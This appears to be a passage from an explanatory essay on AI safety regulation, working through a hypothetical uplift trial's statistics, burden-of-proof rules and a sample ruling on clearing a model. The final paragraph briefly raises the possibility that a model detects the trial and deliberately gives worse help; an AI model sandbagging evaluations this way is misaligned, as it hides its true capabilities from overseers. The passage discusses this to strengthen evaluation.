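Suppose governments and labs agreed a year ago that a model is dangerous if it raises novices' success at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task by 15 percentage points or more. A lab now randomly assigns 80 novices to two groups, with safeguards off. With the model, 8 of 40 succeed (20%). Without it, 4 of 40 do (10%). The difference is 10 points, and its standard error is

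√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 40) ≈ 7.9 points.

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.9, or about −5 to 25 points.

The lab announces that the model had "no significant effect." This is correct, because the interval includes zero. But it also includes 15, so the trial has not excluded an effect that everyone agreed to call dangerous. The ruling depends on the rule they chose:

| Rule | What the data must show | Ruling |
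|---|---|---|
| The body must prove danger | The whole interval is above 15 points | Danger not proved |
| The lab must prove safety | The whole interval is below 15 points | Model not cleared |
| The more likely answer wins | The effect is more likely above 15 points than below | Probably below the line |

Under the third rule, the chance that the true effect exceeds 15 points is about 26%, if every size of effect seemed equally plausible beforehand. In the earlier example, where the loss from delay was a quarter of the loss it would prevent, the lab should have delayed whenever the chance of danger was above 25%. So a ruling of "probably below the line" could still be a reason to wait.

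The burden of proof matters over a wide range of results. With 4 successes in the group without the model, the body could prove danger only if at least 18 of the 40 novices with the model succeeded, and the lab could prove safety only if no more than 4 did. For any result from 5 to 17, neither side could prove its case, so the first two rules would lead to opposite decisions.

The choice of rule also affects how labs design their trials. If the body must prove danger, a lab benefits from running a small, noisy trial, which will rarely prove anything. If the lab must prove safety, it has a reason to pay for a large one. Suppose five teams from different countries repeat the experiment with 80 novices in each group, and the success rates stay the same. The pooled result is 80 of 400 against 40 of 400, a difference of 10 points with an interval of about 5.1 to 14.9. The model's effect is now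 statistically significant, but the lab has also shown that it is below the danger line. The lab would therefore get the clearance it could not get from the earlier trial, which found no significant effect.

A lab would object that a trial with 800 novices is expensive and that competitors will not wait. The real laboratory trial described earlier had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks. The body could reply that the lab controls the model and most of the evidence, so it can resolve the doubt more cheaply than anyone else. This argument is strongest before a release. Withdrawing a product that millions already use also harms them, and a government that wants to do so should have to provide some evidence of its own after the first few days.

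If the agreed rule puts the burden on the lab, the first ruling might read as follows:

> With safeguards off, novices who had the model succeeded 10 percentage points more often than those who did not. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 5 points to an increase of 25. The lab has not shown that the effect is below the agreed limit of 15 points, so we do not clear the model, but we have not found that it is dangerous either. Seven members support this ruling, and two would clear the model because they consider an effect above 15 points unlikely. The ruling lapses in six months or when results from a larger trial are reported.

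The body should also report whether it saw signs that the model had detected the trial and given worse help than it could. If it had, the true effect might be larger than the interval suggests, and recruiting more novices would not correct the error. The lab could still release the model with safeguards, or only to customers it trusts, unless a government decided otherwise. The lab could also object that the 15-point threshold is arbitrary, which is partly true, but it would have to explain why it accepted the threshold before it knew its result.
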